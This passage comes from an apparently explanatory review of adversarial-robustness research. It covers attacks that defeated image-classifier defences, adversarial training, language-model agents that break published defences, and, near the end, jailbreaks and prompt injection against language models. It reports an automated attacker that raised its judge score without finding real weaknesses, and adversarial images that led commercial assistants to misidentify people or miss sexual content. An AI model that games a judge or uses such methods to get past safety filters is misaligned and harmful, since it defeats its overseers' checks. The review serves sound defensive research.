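Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it against their own MNIST network. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 24% when it had to reach the least likely label. They attributed the difference from the earlier test to their network and to their threshold of 0.0029, about a hundred times lower than the 0.3076 used in that test. They noted that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, 60 times as long as the original Carlini–Wagner attack.

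Their main objection was to the size of the changes. In the successful untargeted attacks, the most altered pixel changed by an average of 0.79 on a 0–1 scale, and some of the digits were hard to recognise. When they clipped every change to at most 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on only 1% of images.

The objection is reasonable, because an attacker who may change an image without limit can beat any classifier. But the 1% figure is weak evidence of robustness at a budget of 0.3. The attack minimises ℓ2 distance rather than the largest change to any one pixel, so an attack designed for an ℓ∞ budget might do much better. The reply also covered only MNIST, because the designers had no suitable implementation of one of the filters they used on colour images.

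Xu and colleagues then tried making the defence unpredictable by choosing the cutoff between black and white at random, usually between about 0.4 and 0.6. This reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. When they adapted the attack to beat cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at the same time, its success rate rose to 46.5%, though with even larger changes to the images. They concluded that squeezing is not immune to adaptive attacks but makes them considerably harder.

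### Raising the confidence of an existing attack

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, beat the final version of the detector by raising κ, a setting in Carlini and Wagner's existing attack. This setting controls how far the wrong label's logit must lead all the others before the attack stops. When the lead is small, squeezing often restores the right label, and the large difference between the model's outputs before and after squeezing triggers the detector. When the lead is large enough, the wrong label survives squeezing, so the two outputs agree and the detector's score stays low.

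The designers had tested only κ = 10. Sharma and Chen kept their thresholds, took 100 images from each dataset and raised κ. These are the untargeted results on CIFAR-10:

| κ | Attacks that fool the network and escape detection | Mean ℓ2 change | Mean largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 |

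This attack is stronger because it makes larger changes, not because it searches the same perturbation set more thoroughly. At κ = 50, the largest change is about 33/255, four times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Sharma and Chen considered the distortion minimal, but they showed sample images and did not test this on people. On MNIST, a variant that also penalises ℓ1 distance reached 97%, but it changed the most altered pixel by 0.97 on average, so the designers' objection applies here too.

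The detector therefore makes attacks harder, but the detection rates of 85% to 98% apply only to the settings its designers tried. A follow-up note to their first paper, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), has the same limitation. It reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the best attacks known at the time.

### Ten detectors from seven papers

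Feature squeezing was one of many detectors researchers proposed around that time. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector was present, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters.

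Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who ignored them. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from their own attack, but it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Against a fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

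The informed attack required a way to fool the classifier and the detector together. For one detector, a separate network that rejects an image when its output D(x) is positive, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into a classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". They gave this label the score

(D(x) + 1) · (highest logit of the original classifier)

The extra label gets the highest score exactly when D(x) is positive, so the standard attack on this combined classifier, aimed at a real label, also evades the detector. It succeeded on every MNIST image, with a mean ℓ2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 on the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice of loss function often makes a detector look much more robust than it is.

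Hiding the parameters from the attacker didn't help much. In a test of a similar detector, the attacker had half of the training data and the defender had the other half. The attacker trained a copy of the defender's model and made images to fool the copy. Of these images, 98% also fooled the defender's model, with a mean change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither side used a detector.

Some detectors relied on quirks of a dataset. One used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. On MNIST, adversarial images used the least important patterns far more than ordinary digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image border, where ordinary digits are almost always pure black but attacks had left faint traces. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10 photographs,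 which have no such border, the difference disappeared.

Another detector rejected images whose internal features looked unlike those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than their originals. On MNIST, it worked better than most detectors, and beating it required a mean change of 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice.

He and colleagues tested whether several weak detectors could make a strong one. They combined three from these papers on CIFAR-10 and rejected any image that at least one of them flagged. The mean ℓ2 change needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. The detectors tended to miss the same images. Images made to fool either of the first two also fooled the third more than 90% of the time, although images made to fool the third fooled each of the others only about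 20% of the time.

### Getting round useless gradients

Other defences try to classify attacked images correctly instead of rejecting them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examines all nine non-certified defences at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, while staying within the budget that each defence was claimed to withstand.

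It groups the seven by how they spoil the gradient. Some include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The workaround from the first section, which ignores this step when computing the gradient, makes sense if the step barely changes the image. With g for the step and f for the classifier that follows it, the approximation is

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

In the earlier example, 3-bit rounding turned a pixel value of 0.62 into 0.57. With the approximation, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering 0.57 would help the attack. If raising it would help, the attacker raises the original pixel in small steps. The rounded value stays at 0.57 until the original passes 0.643, then jumps to 0.71.

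The method, called backward pass differentiable approximation, also works for a layer inside the network if the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates it. The attacker must still use the real step when computing the model's output. Using the approximation there too made the attack completely ineffective on PixelDefend and many times less effective on another defence.

Other defences transform the image at random before classifying it. Averaging the gradient over many draws works against these because, for a random transformation t,

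∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The average gradient therefore points towards changes that work across the possible transformations, not just for a single random one. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

The remaining defences clean the image with a function g, a long chain of computations that makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can search only among images that g leaves unchanged. If a function h produces such images from a variable z, then g(h(z)) = h(z), so the attacker can look for a suitable z without computing a gradient through g.

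Five of the seven defences kept between 0% and 5% accuracy, and PixelDefend kept 9%. The seventh, an MNIST defence, was only partially broken and kept 55%. The paper argues that the defence's underlying principle offers no protection, but that imperfections in its implementation made the theoretically best attack fail. The two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients both trained on attacked images. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%, in line with their own measurements, and the other kept 15% at half the attack budget.

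PixelDefend's 9% is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues measured with SPSA, so neither figure is likely to be specific to the attack that produced it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also lists warning signs that an evaluator can check:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the network does better than one with access;
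- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Attacks on it changed the image in ways that resembled the target object, which looked like a sign of real robustness. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions were masking the gradient. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, standard adaptive techniques lowered the defence's accuracy from 62% to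 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

### Misleading an attacker who only sees scores

Defenders can also mislead attackers who have no gradients. Such an attacker submits slightly altered images, reads the scores, and keeps a change if it reduces the margin, which is the top label's score minus the runner-up's. A defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, leaves the predicted label alone but alters the scores so that the reported margin is misleading. Its first version divides the possible margins L into intervals of length τ and reports

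2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 8, a true margin of 6 appears as 2 and a true margin of 4 appears as 4. An attacker who has made progress therefore sees the margin grow, and discards the change.

The attacker can respond by keeping changes that raise the reported margin. In the designers' second version, the reported margin rises with the true one in some intervals and falls as the true one rises in others, so neither rule works throughout. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) beats this version with an attack that alternates between the two rules. The attack lowers the reported margin until progress stops, then raises it until progress stops again, and repeats. This reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%.

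Fu and colleagues propose a replacement in which the reported margin jumps between two branches, so that the attacker cannot tell which rule applies. They report that it holds up better than AAA under their own adaptive attacks, but acknowledge that it offers no protection against attackers who use only the predicted labels, because it doesn't change those labels. For the same reason, neither defence removes any adversarial examples, and both only make them harder to find by one kind of search.

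### AutoAttack and what it can miss

AutoAttack, the set of four attacks from the first section, was one response to so many failed evaluations. It gives every defence the same strong test. Its PGD versions set their step sizes automatically, so a defence's designers cannot weaken the test by choosing bad ones, and its gradient-free attack helps detect masked gradients. This makes AutoAttack much harder to pass than the FGSM tests in many early papers, but it still uses a fixed definition of an error.

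Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe defences for which that idea is wrong. A classifier with ten labels gets ten more, one dummy label for each real one. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards the dummy label for cats. In use, the model converts dummy labels back to real ones, so it answers "cat" whether the real or the dummy cat label scores highest.

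AutoAttack tries to make any other label score higher than the true one. Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. An attack that changes them to 2.5, 4 and 2 has met its goal, since dummy cat now beats cat. But the model still answers "cat". A real success requires another animal to beat both cat labels, and nothing in AutoAttack's objective pushes towards that. The attack by Yu and colleagues lowers the scores of the real and the dummy label together, adjusting the weight on each as it goes. They compared it with standard attacks on one such defence, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

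| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.7% |
| PGD | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack | 56.8% |
| DAWA, 100 steps | 35.6% |
| DAWA, 1,000 steps | 26.4% |

The reported accuracy of a leading defence of this type falls from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under an attack with a different objective. Giving AutoAttack more computing time would not have helped, because it was optimising the wrong objective.

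Rounding errors in the gradient can also make fixed attacks fail. Yu and colleagues build on earlier work that traced some overestimates of robustness to these errors. Dividing all the logits by the gap between the two highest reduces the errors. In the earlier work, an attack with this correction took 100 steps to achieve results comparable to those AutoAttack achieved in 4,900.

AutoAttack is therefore most informative about defences that resemble those its designers had in mind.

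### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Fu and colleagues mention a 2021 tool by Yao and colleagues that automates part of the work. Language models that can read papers and write code allow a more direct test of this claim, since they could in principle do all of the work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published image defences. An agent, a program that lets the model run code and act on the results, receives a defence's description and code and must produce images that defeat it. The researchers started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that clearly proposed a defence, had public code, and differed enough from one another. After a few hours of work on each, they got the code running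 for 46, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 cleaner ones from a Google self-study course that rewrites published defences as exercises.

| Agent | Exercises beaten | Real defences beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on real defences | 54% | 21% |

The exercises use the same kinds of defence as the research code but are much easier to read, so the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with disorganised code. However, the two sets do not contain exactly the same defences. Giving an agent the paper that had already broken a defence hardly improved its success rate.

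The agents broke some real defences without human help, which contradicts the strongest form of the claim by Tramèr and colleagues. In early 2025, however, they failed on about four out of five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced it several times since, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The benchmark is also limited evidence about the defences. A model might have seen published breaks of some defences in training, and gradient-free search can beat many of the defences without any analysis. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so an agent that succeeds has not definitively broken the original defence. Nor is an agent's failure evidence that a defence is robust.

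### Which defences people chose to attack

None of these studies chose its defences at random, but two covered nearly all the defences in a narrow field. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria. Neither study could pick only defences that were easy to break, so their results are good evidence about the defences of 2017 and early 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate a variety of strategies, and Carlini and colleagues could include only defences whose code still ran.

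The share of defences broken in these studies is probably higher than the share that would break if someone attacked all defences equally hard. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work found ineffective, but their search turned up 1,652 papers that might propose one. They also note that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to report several breaks, and a team that fails to break a defence has even less to publish.

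Nicholas Carlini wrote or co-wrote most of the group studies in this section, so they are not fully independent. This matters less for successful attacks than for claims of robustness, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered images through the model.

A successful attack refutes only a particular design at a particular budget, so other defences using the same idea may still work. Several of the ICLR 2018 papers proposed combining their method with adversarial training, and the accuracies of 0% and 9% apply to the method alone. A detector can also force attackers to make larger changes to the image without stopping them, as feature squeezing did on MNIST. Whether that is useful depends on how much a larger change hinders the attacker.

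Nearly all of these defences were research prototypes, and attacks on commercial systems have often succeeded without being adaptive. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD against publicly available CLIP models, which match images with text. They submitted the altered images to commercial systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or overlook sexual content, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The attackers had no access to the commercial models' weights and knew nothing about their architecture or training.

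## Training experiments that vary the attack

The defences in the previous section differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why one failed and another worked. The experiments in this section use adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images instead of the originals. Researchers keep the network, the data and the budget fixed, change only the attack used in training, and test the trained network with other attacks.

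### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, S for the allowed changes and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the worst change to each image while the network stays fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the network to lower the loss on those worst cases. If the result were close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget, whatever attack one used.

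In practice, training alternates between the two for each small batch of images:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget of each image.
2. Run the attack against the current network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the attacked images and their original labels.
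4. Move the parameters a small step against this gradient and go on to the next batch.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, even though the worst-case images depend on the network. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. But ReLU networks are not smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

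Because the attack only approximates the worst case, training lowers only the loss that the attack finds. That loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding the network's mistakes.

### Training on a single step

Generating the attacks takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. For *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the public code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, and full training took about 83 hours. Training with FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image, would be several times faster.

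Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, show that training on a single-step attack has two very different solutions. One is a robust network. The other, which they call a degenerate minimum, is a network h for which

L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max over x′ within ε of x of L(h(x′), y)

Here x_FGSM is the image that FGSM produces. In the degenerate solution, the loss is low at x_FGSM but high elsewhere in the perturbation set. This solution and the robust one both reach the lowest possible training loss, so the training objective does not favor the robust one. The one-dimensional model in an earlier section, whose slope was zero at the original input, is a small example of a degenerate solution.

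They found signs of this in Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that other researchers had trained on a single-step attack with a budget of 16/256. They compared the single-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 images. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to an image was 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained version (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's, so it had not vanished, but it was a poor indicator of where the loss was high. Even undefended networks could easily classify single-step images made against the trained network, so training had weakened the attack more than it had strengthened the network.

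Changes computed on an undefended network often fooled the adversarially trained network. The gradient is least reliable at the original image, and a single-step attack that first takes a small random step away from that image also often fooled the trained network.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues added images to the training data that had been attacked using other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these attacks, because they don't depend on its parameters. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 defence competition, in which attackers had no access to the network. By 2020, better transfer attacks had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network to 22% at a perturbation size of 16/255. In a note added that year, they wrote that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their method.

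### Collapse within an epoch

Wong and colleagues showed that single-step training can nevertheless work. They start FGSM from a random point within the budget and clip the result to the budget. This table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
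| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

The third row shows robustness carrying over from a weak attack to a strong one. The network was trained only on single-step attacks and still kept 46.1% accuracy under a far more thorough search. But increasing the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced this accuracy to zero, and accuracy on unaltered images did not reveal the failure.

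Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first gains some robustness, then suddenly loses it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it through FGSM training of a ResNet-18, a common small image network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The collapse came around epoch 23, where an epoch is one pass through the training images:

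| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. If it is 1, the gradient points the same way throughout the perturbation set, and FGSM finds the worst change. If it is near 0, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the rest of the set. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so testing with FGSM would have given nearly the right answer, but within an epoch that test became useless.

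Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the network every few dozen batches. Most of the robustness disappeared within 75 batches. Over the 200 to 300 batches before that, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32. This drop gives a short warning of the collapse, but measuring once per epoch misses it. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network, so using more than one step does not guarantee a reliable test.

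### Why single-step training fails

Wong and colleagues suspected that random starts help by giving the network more varied attacks, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that variety was not the reason. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so its images always lie at the corners of the perturbation set. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion restricted ten-step PGD training to these corners, the network kept 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

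They argue that a random start helps mainly because it makes the change to the input shorter. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random start produces a change with about the same average ℓ2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear, which is more accurate over shorter distances. Training with the plain 7/255 step gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a plain 8/255 step. They stopped all three training runs before any collapse.

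This also explains why the random start has limits. It raised the largest budget at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy fell to 0%. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at larger budgets. The pattern is less clear on ImageNet. At 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

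In a network with one layer and four filters, they found that one filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies fine noise, and that its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the change to particular filters in deeper networks.

Pan examined why training does not undo the damage. The experiment compared the current weights with a running average of past weights, which kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Reducing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust network. This is close to what Tramèr and colleagues predicted, since both solutions have about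 the same training loss.

Other researchers describe the collapse differently. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a few training attacks begin to lower the loss they are supposed to raise shortly before the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the training attack as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it used for several classes at once. These accounts are compatible, but none of them shows which change comes first in a deep network.

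### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to test the network with PGD during training and stop when its accuracy against PGD drops. This raised that accuracy from 0% to 38.9% for the first network in Wong and colleagues' table, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead add a penalty, GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse even at budgets of 32/255, or over 200 epochs at 8/255. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which uses up much of the time saved by avoiding PGD. *SORA* (2026) surveys later methods, such as adding more random noise, adjusting the step size for each image, and penalising the training attacks that lower the loss.

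Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. This works only if the average itself stays robust, which it did not do for long in plain FGSM training. Pan therefore combines the reset with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs on original and attacked images close together. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for small networks:

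| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Noise plus a penalty on loss-lowering attacks | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Each method keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out images, which is why plain FGSM does not score zero. Most of the fast methods beat plain PGD training, but averaging the weights adds about six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, so the last row is the fairer comparison. Pan's method matches that row on CIFAR-10 and is slightly ahead on the other two datasets, with roughly half the computation for training. The 8.74% in the third row is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests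 that some runs failed.

The evidence that the reset prevents collapse is thin. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed and none of the four runs with it did, but Pan calculates that four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset never triggered on the other two datasets, so the gains there come from the training loss. In one of the runs that collapsed without the reset, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared. The reset would not have caught that failure because it relies on held-out accuracy.

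### What resisting PGD implies

PGD training with several steps avoids this collapse at the usual budget. Mądry and colleagues make the broader claim that a network that resists PGD will resist every first-order attack (one that uses only the gradient of the loss).

Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other first-order attack will do much better than PGD. They base this on the restarts described in the first section, which ended at nearly equal losses even though the maxima they found were far apart and in almost perpendicular directions. If a much higher maximum exists, it must be hard to reach by following gradients. If they are right, a network that resists PGD would also resist almost every attack in current use, since nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. They compare this to cryptography, which requires security only against attackers with limited computing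 power.

Whether the conjecture holds depends on the network. It fails when something masks the gradient, as many of the defences in the previous section did. It also concerns one loss function, and increasing that loss is not always the best way to cause a wrong label, as the defence with dummy labels showed. Restarts that all end at a similar loss are therefore good evidence about the network tested, but weak evidence about a network with a different design.

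The conjecture has held up well for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. In their own tests, the lowest accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network under attack was 45.8%. The team released the weights of a CIFAR-10 network in December 2017 and, on the page for its *cifar10 challenge* (2017), invited anyone to attack it. In April 2026, RobustBench listed their network's accuracy as 44.04% under AutoAttack and listed no stronger attack on it. The listed network has 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images, while the paper reports 87.3%, so the two may not be exactly the same network.

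The network's accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, which overstated its robustness by about six points. The collapsed ResNet-18's training attack overstated its robustness by about 87 points. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the original paper's figure by less than two points, a much smaller drop than PixelDefend's.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows a similar decline. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% under the 40-step attack used in training and 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

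PGD training also needs a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

### The leaderboard and the remaining gap

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their lowest accuracy under any known attack at 8/255. The highest entry from 2018 has 44.04%, and the highest from 2019 has 59.53%. Later entries reached 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 result, from the network of Bartoldson and colleagues described earlier, was still in first place in April 2026. That network has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images, so attacks still lower its accuracy by about 20 points. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best network on RobustBench has 42.66% accuracy under attack and 75.22% without.

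Most of the progress has come from larger networks and more data. The leading CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million generated images in addition to the dataset's 50,000 training images. Pan warns that results can be misleading when information about the test set influences training, and cites a 2025 paper by Pan, Tang and colleagues on whether generated images too similar to the test images inflate RobustBench scores.

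Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that relate robust accuracy to the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. From these curves, they predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, about the level they estimate for people. They also predict that going far beyond their own result by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. On these estimates, the gap between networks and people accounts for about 16 of the 26 points between the record and a perfect score. Extrapolating this far is uncertain, and a better training method could change the curves.

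RobustBench also shows how well AutoAttack's results have lasted. Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, only four have a best known accuracy more than half a point below their AutoAttack result:

| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |
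| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% |

All four add an unusual component to the network. MeanSparse, for example, modifies the internal signals of a network that has already had adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it seemed to add 1.6 points to the leading network, but under an adaptive attack the modified network scored 0.6 points below the original. For conventional networks with adversarial training, other attacks have rarely changed AutoAttack's figure. This may be partly because researchers have put less effort into attacking them, since an unusual component gives researchers a reason to design a new attack.

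### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues tested whether robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to others. They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Robustness to one type did not always bring robustness to another and sometimes reduced it. The result could also depend on the size of the perturbations, so they recommend testing a wide range of sizes before concluding that robustness transfers.

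Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with ℓ2 attacks. Their MNIST network kept good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse people. They measured this apparently strong transfer with PGD, and there is reason to doubt PGD in this case.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) give that reason in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained an MNIST network on gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. Its accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks, which they attribute partly to gradient masking. Masking is easy to learn on MNIST because, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues also point out, a network can resist ℓ∞ changes by rounding pixels to black or white, as feature squeezing does. Rounding leaves almost no gradient to follow, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can still push a few pixels past the halfway point.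 The ℓ2 result of Mądry and colleagues may be too high for the same reason.

Masking was only part of the explanation. Tramèr and Boneh also found that, on CIFAR-10, networks trained on several kinds of attack were less robust to each kind than networks trained on that kind alone. They prove that such a trade-off must exist for a simple artificial distribution. Training on more kinds of attack therefore protects a network against more of them, but the protection against each can be weaker.

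### Attacks nobody has run

A training experiment can show that a defence fails or that it withstands the attacks tested, but not that it would withstand every other attack. The best known accuracy on RobustBench is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it has fallen for some entries since they were added.

For very small networks, researchers can check an experiment against the truth. Wong and colleagues trained two MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, one with FGSM from a random start and one with 40-step PGD. They then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to verify both networks at a budget of 0.1:

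| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 97.53% | 96.8% |
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% |

PGD had overstated the robustness of both networks by at most one percentage point, and the network trained on the weaker attack was just as robust as the other. The calculation was too large to finish at 0.3, the budget used in training, or for networks on any dataset beyond MNIST, so Wong and colleagues had to rely on attacks alone for their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results.

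## Defences for language models under fixed and adaptive attacks

The exact check at the end of the previous section needed a clear perturbation set, which was every image within 0.1 of the original. A prompt, the text a person gives to a language model, has no equally clear set, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request and two requests for the same thing may have no words in common. Researchers therefore usually ignore distance from the original prompt and judge an attack by what the model does in response.

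### Judging the output

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's developer has forbidden, such as help with making a weapon. In a prompt injection, the user is usually innocent. Someone else hides instructions in text that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them.

Let a be the text that the attacker controls, u the rest of the input, and m the system under attack. The attack succeeds if

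J(m(u, a)) = 1

where J is a judge that returns 1 when the output meets the attacker's goal. A jailbreaker usually writes the whole of the user's message, while an injector may control a single email. The condition involves no original input and no true label. It is close to the security definition of Gilmer and colleagues, which counts any input that an attacker designs to cause an error.

The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. The second can be far higher.

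The judge can also be wrong. A program can often check whether an injected instruction made the model send an email, but deciding whether an answer contains forbidden content usually takes another language model. Mistakes matter more when the attacker can try repeatedly. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless outputs as successes, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of recording at least one success, even if the model never produces a harmful output. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe an automated attacker that learned to raise its score without showing any real weakness in the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

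### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

| Kind | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
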